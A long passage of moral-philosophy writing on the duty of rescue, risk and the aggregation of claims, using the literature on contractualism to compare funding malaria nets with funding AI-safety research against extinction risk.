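Unger changed the details of such cases to see which ones mattered. If the driver hears about the injured man over the radio from miles away, people still think he should go, so distance doesn't seem to explain the difference. Unger concluded that the usual reaction to the letter is distorted, because the need is so vast that any gift feels futile and because the dying children are less conspicuous than a bleeding man at the roadside. In another of his cases, Bob has put most of his savings into a rare car that he can't insure. A runaway train is about to kill a child, and Bob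 can save her only by switching it onto a siding, where it will wreck the car. Most people think he must, which suggests that the duty to rescue can require far more than muddying one's clothes.

Unger's method has the weakness that Kagan found in Rachels's comparison of Smith and Jones. For instance, distance might not matter when only one driver can help, but matter when millions of people can.

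### Distance, emergencies and cumulative cost

Frances Kamm thinks distance does matter, and tests this with two cases that differ only in distance. A tourist abroad can save one of many drowning children by putting 500 dollars into a machine that scoops the child out of the water. Only the tourist knows about the children, and nobody else can help. In one case the pond is beside her, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the tourist has a stronger duty when the pond is beside her. For Kamm, nearness depends roughly on how far a person's means of helping extend, so someone with arms long enough to reach across India would be near a pond on the far side. She suggests that morality lets people give extra weight to their own lives, and that in return they must take responsibility for what happens around them.

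Many people see no difference between Kamm's two versions. Even if she is right, she has shown only that the duty to a nearby child is stronger. The duty to a distant child could still be strong. An AI catastrophe would happen on the donor's own street as well as everywhere else. Kamm counts nearness to the source of a threat too, and the donor may live a few miles from a company building the systems. So if distance matters, it oddly gives the donor a little more reason to fund AI safety than to buy bed nets for the Congo.

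A second reply is that the pond is an emergency, whereas malaria is a standing need. Emergencies are rare and can happen to anyone, so a rule that whoever is nearby must help requires little of each person over a lifetime and protects everybody, including the helpers. A rule that rich people must relieve every standing need would give them no such protection. But this argument treats rescue as a kind of mutual insurance, and someone who will never need help must still save the child in the pond.

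Violetta Igneski defends the distinction differently. She argues that the duty at the pond is determinate because one particular child needs one particular thing now, whereas a donor to poverty relief is free to decide whom to help, when and how. This could explain why the donor may skip one appeal, but not why the donor may skip them all. AI safety work is even less determinate than aid, since nobody knows which project would prevent a catastrophe or when.

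The most persuasive reply is that small sacrifices add up. Travis Timmerman imagined a woman who, every day for the rest of her life, passes hundreds of shallow ponds with a drowning child in each. Each rescue takes five minutes, during which hackers steal 200 dollars from her bank account. No single rescue is a large sacrifice, but if she must always save the next child, she will never do anything else. Timmerman thinks it is permissible for her to stop at some point and keep something for herself, even though a child will then drown.

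If that is right, the cost that matters is the total over a person's life. The limit protects a nurse who has given away a third of her salary for twenty years, but does little for a rich donor who has given almost nothing. The same limit applies to AI safety because, although a catastrophe would happen only once, another million could always pay for a little more work to prevent it.

### Whether to give and where to give

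In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Theron Pummer rejects the view that someone who may keep her money may also give it to any harmless charity she likes. He reports that about half of the people he has asked, at least three hundred in all, found the view plausible.

Pummer imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. A bystander can stop either train by putting his arm on the track, but he can't reach both tracks in time. He is permitted to refuse, because losing an arm is a great sacrifice. But if he decides to sacrifice his arm, it seems wrong to save the one rather than the hundred. Pummer concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative that requires no greater sacrifice.

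Jeff McMahan found this hard to accept, because it implies that the only person who does wrong is also the only person who does any good. Pummer replies that an act's status often depends on the alternatives. Saving the one would be fine if that were the only rescue available, but when the larger rescue is also available, it means refusing to save ninety-nine more people without any greater sacrifice. Another worry is that people who hear this will keep their money to avoid doing wrong. Pummer answers that a principle can be true even if believing it has bad effects. He adds that if even a few donors moved to much better charities, the gain could exceed the loss from those who stopped giving.

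The principle applies most clearly within a cause. Pummer cites the claim that 40,000 dollars can train a guide dog for one blind American or reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, in two thousand people in Africa. Someone who cares equally about all blind people should not pay for the dog. Between causes, a donor may care more about one than another, and Pummer counts a loss to her personal projects as a sacrifice. But he thinks a small extra sacrifice doesn't excuse a large loss of good. Suppose the bystander would lose his arm whether he saved the one or the hundred, and saving the hundred would also give him a mild sore throat. He still may not save the one instead.

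In his later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer compares a child in a pond, whom a passer-by can save for 6,000 dollars, with a malaria charity that saves a life for 3,000. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that someone with only 6,000 dollars must walk past the pond and save two people through the charity, unless a reason such as a special connection to the child permits otherwise. The reviewer expects many readers to disagree, and this does seem a lot to ask of someone who can hear the child.

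The donor with a million dollars is in a similar position. Even if she is permitted to keep the money, she may not be free to choose between nets and the AI grant once she decides to give it away. If the estimates are 200 lives for the nets and 100 for the grant, she probably is free, because the second figure involves so much guesswork. Pummer allows that there may be no single best charity, only a group that nobody can rank with confidence. But if she believes that her million would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million, the grant in expectation saves forty times as many people as the nets. Pummer's principle would then count against the nets, unless the small chance of success is a relevant difference. The principle counts against the grant if she believes that safety grants achieve nothing.

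### Identified and statistical people

Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for an operation on one small girl but resist a tax that would keep hospitals from deteriorating, although worse hospitals will also cause deaths. The girl is an identified person, while those who will die from the decline in hospitals are statistical people, since nobody can say beforehand who they will be.

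Health ethicists call the urge to help the girl the rule of rescue, and they disagree about whether it is a moral rule or only a fact about psychology. An identified person can ask for help, and refusing her means refusing somebody in particular. Rescue also usually improves her chances a lot, while prevention improves each person's chances only slightly. Norman Daniels thinks it matters when risk is concentrated in one person. In one of his cases, a doctor has five tablets and Alice will die unless she gets all of them, while five other people each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying unless they get one. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Daniels would treat Alice.

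Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that future patients are as real as present ones. If one of the five is going to die, he will then be just as badly off as Alice is now. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, agrees with Daniels that Alice has a stronger claim than any one of the five, but he doesn't think the doctor must treat her. He imagines that there is time to stop only one of two automatic firing squads. The first will shoot the one person in front of it, and the second will shoot one of a thousand captives, picked at random. Kelleher sees no moral reason to stop the first rather than the second.

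Whether a person is identified depends on what the helper knows, which is another reason to doubt that identity matters. Suppose a sealed envelope contained the names of the 200 children whom the nets will save. If the donor opened it, the children would become identified, but they would have no more to lose than before.

The people saved by bed nets are statistical too, although supporters of aid often compare a child under a net to the child in the pond. Even afterwards, nobody can tell which child would have died without a net. A donor who favours identified people should therefore pay for operations instead. Suppose a hospital asks for 50,000 dollars to save a named child with a heart defect. A million dollars would save twenty such children, compared with 200 through nets. To choose the operations, the donor must count an identified life as worth more than ten statistical ones. None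 of these philosophers goes that far, and Daniels suggests that concentrated risk may matter only for breaking ties.

The potential victims of an AI catastrophe fit neither description well. A donor who funds bed nets knows roughly how many people she will save but not which ones, whereas with extinction she knows who would die, because everyone would, but not whether it will happen.

The table below compares the four kinds of help. The figures for the operation, the nets and the grant are assumed. The 63% is the chance that 5,000 dollars' worth of nets saves at least one child, if the nets work as expected and save one child on average.

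| | Child in a pond | Operation on a named child | Malaria nets | AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the helper | Muddy clothes and a few minutes | 50,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars per life, or 1 million for 200 lives | 1 million dollars |
| Chance that the act makes a difference | Close to 100% | High, if nobody else would pay | About 63% for 5,000 dollars, close to 100% for 1 million | 1 in 80 million |
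| Who benefits | A child whom the helper can see | A child whose name the donor knows | Children whom nobody can pick out, even afterwards | Everyone alive, if it helps anyone |
| Immediacy | Minutes | Weeks | Months, with protection lasting a few years | Unknown, perhaps years or decades |
| Other possible rescuers | None, or a few bystanders | Anyone who sees the appeal | Millions of donors, and governments | Donors, governments and the AI companies themselves |

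The nets differ from the pond on every row, but on the second row the grant differs from the pond much more than the nets do. This is the main reason to doubt that the duty of easy rescue requires the grant.

### The tiny chance of making a difference

Kelleher defends helping people through tiny reductions in risk. Suppose each of 300 million people has a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from some disease, and a programme halves that chance, saving 30 lives. Each person's risk falls by only 1 in 10 million, about the risk an American accepts on an average car trip. Each person could reasonably give up that reduction so that a dying patient could be treated. It may then seem reasonable for a health service to pay for the treatment instead of the programme, even though the treatment saves fewer people.

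The medical ethicist Tony Hope objected with the case of a trapped miner whom a rescue party can save. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so the party expects 0.1 deaths. With 100,000 rescuers, each is safer, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but about ten will die to save one miner. Hope concluded that if we look only at each person's tiny risk, we overlook the deaths.

Kelleher finds the comparison imperfect. Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, whereas patients who miss out on prevention keep a risk they already had, and failing to help may be less serious than harming. He still concludes that, other things being equal, prevention should not count for less just because it works through tiny reductions in risk.

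His conclusion supports the nets more strongly than the grant, because "tiny" can describe either the benefit to each person or the chance that anybody benefits at all. In the programme for 300 million people, each person's benefit is tiny, but some people who would have died will almost certainly live. With the grant, both are tiny. Suppose the second firing squad instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting all thousand captives and otherwise shoots nobody. Each captive still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the expected number of deaths is still one. But stopping this squad would almost certainly save nobody, while stopping the first would certainly save one person. Many people who were indifferent before would now stop the first squad.

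Small chances can still create duties. An engineer who could cut the risk of a reactor meltdown by 1 in a million with a ten-minute check ought to do it, even though it would probably make no difference. She has this duty because the check takes her so little time and effort. The grant is different, because the same million dollars could save 200 children. Pummer also makes an exception, which the Notre Dame review calls "risky diffusion", to his rule about saving more people. If there is very little chance of saving the larger number, the agent may, and perhaps must, save the one person she can reach.

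So the tiny chance seriously weakens the duty to make the grant. As long as the same money could buy nets instead, it probably defeats the duty, though the donor may still be permitted to choose the grant. It does not weaken the case for nets. *When many small claims can outweigh one large claim* considers whether a claim should shrink in proportion to the probability.

### Relying on other people

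Someone can pull a child from a pond without help, but a safety grant prevents a catastrophe only if other people also act, for example if companies use the methods it pays for and governments enforce the rules it helps to design. Singer's remark about bystanders concerns people who could act instead of the rescuer, so it doesn't address cases where others must act as well.

Suppose a man is trapped under a car that takes four people to lift. If three are already lifting, a passer-by must join them. If nobody else will come, she has no duty to try to lift it alone, but she should shout for help. So when a rescue depends on others, a person can have no duty to attempt it alone but still have a duty to get others to act. This gives a donor reason to fund work that brings governments and companies together before work that is useless without their cooperation.

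If some cooperation is likely, reliance on others weakens the duty but doesn't remove it. An honest estimate of 1 in 80 million already includes the chance that companies and governments will fail to act, so a donor who starts from that figure shouldn't discount it again for that.

Bed nets also depend on other people, such as the health workers who deliver them and the parents who hang them. But those people are already doing their part, and the estimates of lives saved account for unused nets. This dependence would defeat the case for nets only if delivery collapsed, as it might in a district that has lost its clinics.

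### Not knowing whether the help works

Singer assumed in 1971 that relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own block. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Larry Temkin doubt that aid is so simple. According to the Notre Dame review, they think aid can weaken a government's accountability to its citizens and impose donors' priorities on poor people, so it may do more harm than good. The reviewer criticises Pummer for assuming that charities save lives the way someone pulling a child from a pond does.

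Not knowing how much an act will help is different from not knowing whether it will help or harm. A passer-by who thinks a rope has a 50% chance of reaching a drowning man should still throw it. But suppose she finds two levers beside a flooded lock and knows one would drain the water and the other would raise it. If she can't tell which is which, she has no duty to pull either.

The case for nets mostly involves the first kind of doubt. The trials and the survey that GiveWell relies on are good evidence that nets help, even if the number of lives saved is uncertain. Deaton and Temkin's criticism applies better to large payments that prop up governments than to bed nets. If they were right about nets too, the duty to buy them would no longer hold, because rescuing one child would prevent the rescue of others.

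Doubts about AI safety work are partly of the second kind, because the research may speed up the development of dangerous systems. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 40 million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then 1 in 200 million, or 40 lives instead of 100. At even odds the expected cut is zero, and the donor no longer has a duty to make the grant. She can reduce the risk of doing harm by choosing work that is unlikely to backfire, such as training inspectors. *Complicity of safety researchers and funders in AI development* considers what she is responsible for if it does backfire.

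### When the rescuer is also in danger

Unlike the man at the pond, who is safe on the bank, the donor would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so her grant is partly self-defence. This doesn't cancel her duty, just as a passenger who can plug a leak in a crowded boat must do it for the others' sake even though he would also save himself. If anything, his own benefit makes the rescue less of a sacrifice. But the donor's own benefit is very small. Even if she would pay 10 million dollars to escape certain death, at that rate cutting her risk of death by 1 in 80 million is worth about 12 cents to her.

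A more serious difficulty is that the child in the pond can't swim, but most of the other people at risk from AI could contribute something to their own protection. Kelleher considers a similar objection to preventive medicine, that healthy people should reduce their own small risks so that the money can go to patients who can't help themselves. He answers that individuals rarely have a good reason to make an effort for such a tiny gain, so somebody else has to organise prevention. A million dollars divided among eight billion people is about a hundredth of a cent each. Similarly, nobody could protect herself from an AI catastrophe by spending that amount on her own, and collecting the money would cost more than the money itself.

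This still weakens the claim on the donor. The grant would give eight billion people something they could easily afford together, and people usually leave such jobs to governments and pay for them through taxes. Families in the Congo who need nets often can't pay for them, which strengthens the case for the nets.

The duty of easy rescue may still require her to do something that costs much less than a million dollars. Singer complained that people in 1971 had neither given much money nor written to their representatives to demand more government aid. A letter about AI regulation might take ten minutes. If that time is worth 10 dollars, the same amount spent on nets would save an expected five-hundredth of a life. To match that, the letter would have to cut the risk of extinction by only 1 in 4 trillion. Nobody can check whether a letter does that. But writing one uses none of the money set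 aside for nets, and a donor who thinks the danger is real would struggle to justify not spending the ten minutes.

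## When many small claims can outweigh one large claim

The AI grant saves 100 lives in expectation only if the donor adds up eight billion tiny reductions in risk. According to premise 4 of the argument from rescue, she shouldn't, because no number of weak claims can outweigh a strong one. She should instead compare only the strongest claim on each side. The premise seems right when the weak claims concern headaches, but less so when they concern lost legs, and philosophers disagree about whether it holds for small risks of death.

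### Why some philosophers refuse to add claims

People often accept a small harm to avoid a larger one, such as a filling that prevents months of toothache. This makes sense because the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit. Critics say that utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes this as a failure to respect the separateness of persons, a phrase associated with John Rawls. C. S. Lewis, quoted in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), similarly argued that if two people in a room both have toothache, nobody there feels a pain twice as bad.

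Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, drew a radical conclusion from this. He imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other dying people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If the others told him that five deaths were worse than one, he could ask whom they were worse for. Taurek thought that anyone else who owned the drug could also give it to David. If Taurek cared equally about all six, he would flip a coin to give each a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

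The argument assumes that a third party may do whatever David may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned this with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Most people think the second stranger may keep his arm, even though the first will then die. Taurek's assumption implies that a bystander may also save the arm and let the first stranger die, and Taurek accepted this. But the second stranger would be giving up his own arm, while the bystander gives up nothing, so she doesn't have his excuse.

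Scanlon also refused to add up different people's claims, but he did not go as far as Taurek. In his best-known example, a technician is getting extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. The only way to help him is to interrupt the World Cup final for fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon compares the technician's objection with each viewer's objection separately. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so the station should stop the broadcast, however large the audience. If the objections were added up, and each viewer's annoyance counted for a millionth of the technician's agony, any audience of more than a million would justify leaving him there.

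### Three positions on headaches and legs

Suppose a doctor can either save one young adult from death or spare many other people a mild day-long headache. In a second case, she can either save the young adult or prevent many other people from each losing a leg. The three main positions on aggregation give different answers.

| Position | Can enough headaches outweigh the death? | Can enough lost legs outweigh the death? |
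|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes |
| No aggregation | No | No |
| Limited aggregation | No | Yes |

Full aggregation adds up every claim. On this view, if a death is as bad as 1,000 lost legs or 100 million headaches, the doctor should let the young adult die to prevent 1,001 lost legs, or 100 million and one headaches. Utilitarians accept this. So do many people who give extra weight to the worst off, since a finite extra weight only raises the number of headaches needed.

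If claims can't be added together, the strongest claim takes priority however many weaker ones oppose it. Parfit's objection, as Suikkanen reports it, is a case in which Blue and a large group of other people each face 100 weeks of pain. A doctor can spare Blue all 100 weeks or spare each of the others 10. If there are a thousand others, helping them would prevent 10,000 weeks of pain, while helping Blue would prevent 100. Parfit thinks the doctor should help the group if it is large enough, even though Blue's claim is stronger than any one of theirs.

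Limited aggregation adds up only claims that are strong enough relative to the claims they compete with. Voorhoeve (2014) calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A doctor deciding whom to treat ignores any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, then chooses the option that satisfies remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

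Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are too weak to count by asking what each person could permissibly do if the choice were hers. A woman may plausibly save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so cases of paraplegia count against a death, but she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never do. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches could not. Another 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% that both could. Voorhoeve notes that the sample isn't representative.

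The limited view has trouble with more than two options. Suppose the doctor can prevent one death, 1,000 lost legs or a million broken wrists. The legs might outweigh the death, and the wrists might outweigh the legs. But if a broken wrist is too minor to count against a death, the death outweighs the wrists, and her preferences are circular. If all three options are open, she ignores the wrists and saves the legs. If the dying patient then recovers without help, she should treat the wrists instead, although nothing about either group has changed. Her choice between the legs and the wrists therefore depends on an option that she won't choose. *Partial aggregation in ethics* (Horton, 2021) raises both problems.

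Voorhoeve denies that such dependence is implausible, and his test gives him some support. Someone with a broken wrist may insist on her own treatment when another person is about to lose a leg, but perhaps not when another person is dying. The reply is reasonable, but the circle still seems a serious problem for a view whose main attraction is that it matches people's intuitions.

### Saving five people rather than one

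Comparing people's claims one at a time creates a problem when the claims are equal. If a lifeboat can reach either one drowning man or five, the one man's claim is as strong as the claim of each of the five. Scanlon thinks the crew should save the five, because numbers can break a tie. If there were one person on each side, their claims would balance. If a second person were then in danger on one side and the crew chose exactly as before, he could complain that his life made no difference to them. This complaint is his own, so it doesn't depend on combining his claim with anyone else's.

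Michael Otsuka objects that the second person's claim tips the balance only because another person's claim already matches the one on the other side. That looks like adding the second person's claim to the first's. A more awkward problem is that the crew could also take the second person into account by holding a lottery that gives the larger group better odds.

Jens Timmermann defended a lottery in such cases, and Suikkanen explains why contractualism seems to require one. If the rule is to save the larger group, the one man can object to certain death, whereas under a lottery each person can object only to a chance of death. The lottery is therefore open to the weakest objection, much like Taurek's coin. But this assumes that people can object only to the chances they had beforehand. The losers of the lottery die, and their objection to dying is as strong as the one man's would have been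 if the larger group had been saved.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Ex ante contractualists measure each person's claim by her prospects when the agent acts. On this view, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives someone a claim one-thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists consider the objection of whoever actually ends up worst off, even if nobody can tell beforehand who that will be.

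*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version with the example of a virus that will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

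Ex post contractualists seem to have to choose Vaccine 1 over the others. Some children will almost certainly die if the doctors choose Vaccine 2, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If a full life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 1 gives each child 8 and Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. Anyone choosing for one child alone would pick Vaccine 2, so the doctors can tell every child that they chose as someone acting only for her would have. If they chose Vaccine 3, they couldn't say this to the children it was certain to fail.

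In another of Frick's cases, a miner is trapped underground and will die unless rescuers reach him. The money for the rescue could instead make the mine safer, cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers and saving two lives in expectation. Frick thinks ex ante contractualists should save the trapped man, because his claim is far stronger than any future worker's. He also thinks ex post contractualists have to let him die, because the two expected victims would each have a claim as strong as his, and the larger number decides between equally strong claims.

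Rüger replies that nobody knows whether two workers would die. The chance that the safety work saves at least two lives is about 60%, and ex post contractualists can take this into account. Steuwer suggests they could do so by discounting the claim of whoever fares worst by the chance that she escapes harm, then doing the same for whoever fares second worst, and so on. In the mine, the strongest of these claims has about 87% of the force of the trapped man's and the next about 60%, so the rescuers should still save him.

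### Objections to the ex post version

The vaccine case is the best objection to ex post contractualism, because nearly every parent would choose Vaccine 2. Ex post contractualists could adopt the limited view and allow a million paralysed legs to outweigh 1,000 deaths. But this only helps when the smaller harms are serious. Over a whole country, flying and driving are almost certain to kill someone, yet many people who fly or drive would lose only a little convenience by staying at home.

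In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) thinks contractualists in general face this problem. Many of their principles are aggregation under another name. The rest work only in a few odd cases, and would forbid everything if people applied them to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

A partial reply is that contractualists compare how principles affect people over their whole lives. A rule against a risky convenience would deprive each person of every use of it. Someone who wants to drive, for example, can object to a life without cars. Trivial losses can add up to a serious burden if they all fall on the same person, and contractualists are allowed to sum losses within one life.

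### Objections to the ex ante version

The ex ante version gives its worst answers when many people will die but nobody knows which ones. Frick considers the mine with 1,000 future workers instead of 100, so that the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation. Each worker's claim is the same as before, so an ex ante contractualist still has to rescue the trapped man, and Frick agrees that this goes too far. Or suppose contaminated water will kill exactly 1,000 of the 10 million people in a nearby city, and the money can either make the water safe or free the miner. Each resident faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so the miner has the strongest claim and 1,000 people die. Limited aggregation doesn't help if it discounts each claim by the chance of harm before adding the claims together. A person should probably accept a 1 in 10,000 risk to save a stranger from certain death, so the residents'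 claims would be too weak to count.

Frick lets other moral considerations, such as the much greater loss of life, override contractualism in cases like these. Rüger answers that ex post contractualists could do the same in the vaccine case. He also suspects that a theory that relies on other considerations to correct it whenever it gives the wrong answer isn't worth much by itself.

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante version sacrifices people for small benefits to others. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but shatter and leave the hostages slightly disfigured for life. Someone else has to choose for him, and if she refuses, he will kill everyone. If she can see that a woman named Zeta is in the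 ordinary box, both versions tell her to save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Shooting at the ordinary box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52, so the ex ante version tells her to let the hostage in the ordinary box die.

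With only 20 hostages, the ex ante verdict would reverse, although nobody's possible injury has changed. Frick says that this counts the numbers without aggregating them, since more hostages in heavy glass means a smaller risk for each. All 26 would also agree to the choice if she could ask them. But the verdict changes as soon as somebody looks inside the boxes, and it is hard to see why looking should take away a hostage's protection or restore it.

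*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection, that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for their injuries. An ex ante contractualist might reply that compensation is a separate question, which people can settle once they know who was hurt and the victim's need is certain.

Steuwer tries to fix the ex ante version by using the risks people really face, instead of the risks as they appear to someone who lacks information. In a case he takes from Otsuka, a government can contain a deadly pathogen in two ways. One will make a known man in Florida lose his leg. The other will expose 40 million Californians to dust that will kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic weakness. On Frick's version, each Californian can object only to a 1 in 40 million risk of death, so the government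 should save the man's leg. Steuwer replies that the Californian with the weakness is certain to die if exposed, even though nobody knows who she is, so her objection outweighs the Florida man's.

The same reasoning supports saving the hostage in the ordinary box. But if a genuinely random roulette wheel would pick the Californian only after the government had acted, Steuwer would allow the exposure. On this view, the 1,000 city residents have full claims if their genes already determine who will die, but tiny ones if chance will decide later. Steuwer could truthfully tell each resident how small her risk had been. Still, it is hard to believe that the way chance picks the victims could matter more than 1,000 deaths.

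### Whether refusing to aggregate is inconsistent

The remaining argument against refusing to aggregate relies on the fact that people take small risks for small benefits. Suppose a pill cures a mild headache but kills 1 in 100 million people who take it, about a tenth of the risk of an average car trip. A health minister can give it to a billion people who have headaches today.

1. If only one patient had a headache, the minister should give her the pill, because the tiny risk is worth taking.
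2. What is right for one patient is right for each of the billion.
3. So the minister should hand out all the pills, and about ten people will die.
4. But no number of headaches outweighs even one death, so the minister should not hand them out.

*Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) recommends aggregating claims in every case, which a full aggregationist can do by dropping step 4. Alastair Norcross made a similar point about speed limits. A much lower limit would save lives and cause only inconvenience, yet few people think a government must impose one.

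Ex ante contractualists can accept step 4 when the minister can identify the victims and reject it here, where she can't. She then hands out the pills, unless somebody gives her a list of the ten people who would die. Ex post contractualists can reject step 2. Rüger thinks contractualists should do this, since an option can be best for each person beforehand and still be wrong. He argues that treating more patients makes it more likely that some single person will die, whereas no single person suffers the sum of the headaches. But then the minister must deny a billion people a pill that each would be glad to take, and she can't easily say how many she could have treated before it became wrong.

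The limited view also has to say whether claims depend on people's prospects or on their outcomes. Voorhoeve's paper leaves this open because it only considers choices in which the outcomes are certain. Thinking about whole lives helps with speed limits, since a lower limit slows a driver on every trip, but it doesn't help with a pill that people take once. For the pill, the ex ante answer seems the most plausible, because the policy improves every patient's prospects and nobody has been picked out to die.

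The same answer is much less plausible for the miner and the city, because the miner gains nothing from clean water and the residents gain nothing from his rescue. Premise 4 is therefore safest when the weak claims are headaches and it is certain who would suffer what. If the weak claims are small risks of death, the premise needs the ex ante version, and following that version in the city means letting 1,000 people die to save one.

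## What contractualism says about malaria nets and extinction risk

Like cleaning the city's water, the AI grant would give a huge number of people a tiny benefit each. But the dirty water will certainly kill 1,000 people, whereas the grant will almost certainly save nobody, so the grant looks weak to contractualists who judge by outcomes as well as to those who judge by prospects.

### The argument for nets, step by step

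Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (2023) defends nets from the ex ante version, which measures each person's claim by her prospects beforehand. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, and Rethink Priorities is a research group that compares ways of doing good. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue as follows:

1. It is better to prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise certainly happen than a far larger number of comparatively tiny ones.
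2. Risks work the same way. It is better to remove a few people's large risk of a grave harm than to make tiny cuts in many people's risk of a similar harm.
3. Nets cut some people's risk of dying by much more than work on extinction risk cuts anyone's.

Therefore, other things being equal, a donor who ought to help at all should pay for nets.

Premise 1 comes from Scanlon's case of the technician in the transmitter room. Fischer and his co-author point out that buying nets is easier to justify than rescuing the technician, because the rescue deprives viewers of fifteen minutes of football, while buying nets takes nothing from anyone. They also allow limited aggregation, so enough cases of paraplegia might outweigh a death, but no number of papercuts could.

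To support premise 2, they imagine Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 people who each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy only half a life, but they think the rescuer should probably help Amy. This is less convincing than the technician's case. By Voorhoeve's test, a weaker claim counts if the person who has it may put it before the stronger one, and surely nobody has to accept a 1% chance of death to spare a stranger a 50% chance. The 200 claims would then count, and together they would outweigh Amy's. The premise is easier to defend when the gap between the risks is much wider than fifty to one.

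Premise 3 is easiest to defend for people who don't exist yet. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so any particular future child is extremely unlikely to exist, even with the parents fixed. This makes the child's claim to protection from extinction correspondingly weaker.

Whether the premise holds for people alive today depends on the numbers. Fischer and his co-author cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in a million for an extinction-causing asteroid strike and 1 in 30 for the largest human-made danger apart from AI. They add that people commonly assume a safety effort might cut the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. If this means a ten-thousandth of a 1 in 30 risk, each person's risk falls by 1 in 300,000. If it means an absolute cut of one basis point, each person's risk falls by 1 in 10,000, which is not obviously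 tiny compared with the benefit of a net.

### The donor's million, person by person

At the Congo grant's price of about 6 dollars for each extra net, a million dollars protects about 330,000 people, with two under each net. If the nets save 200 of them, each person's chance of survival rises by about 6 in 10,000, which is about 48,000 times the increase the AI grant gives each living person.

The nets save only twice as many lives in expectation as the grant. The rest of the gap in benefit per person arises because the nets' benefit is spread over 330,000 people and the grant's over eight billion. Cutting extinction risk by a full basis point would give each person about a sixth of the benefit a net gives its user, but at the donor's assumed rate it would cost 8 billion dollars.

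Comparing claims this way can favor the nets even when the AI grant is expected to save far more lives. A donor who believes that her million would cut the risk by 1 in a million expects the AI grant to save 8,000 lives. Each sleeper's claim is still about 600 times as strong as anyone's claim to the grant, so an ex ante contractualist who refuses to add claims should buy the nets and save 200 lives. Many people will think this counts against the theory.

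In the forum discussion of Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Fischer says that his main claim is the conditional in the title, and that he assumed most readers would be skeptical of contractualism. He concludes that anyone who gives views of this kind some credence probably shouldn't want 100% of resources to go to extinction risk. This doesn't mean that all resources should go to nets.

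### Risks that strike everyone at once

Ex post contractualists would clean the city's water, so they seem more likely to favour the AI grant. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that they should still reject most work on catastrophic risk. She criticises longtermism, the view that we often ought to do whatever most improves the lives of people in the very far future. She grants that future people have claims just as living people do, but argues that these claims are usually too weak to compete.

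In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, where each person faces a 1 in a million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

Ex ante, each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each citizen stands to gain a 1 in 2 million chance of one. Limited aggregation doesn't help the citizens. Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him, but he must still cross. Since nobody may put avoiding such a small risk before saving a stranger's life, the citizens' claims don't count against the patients'.

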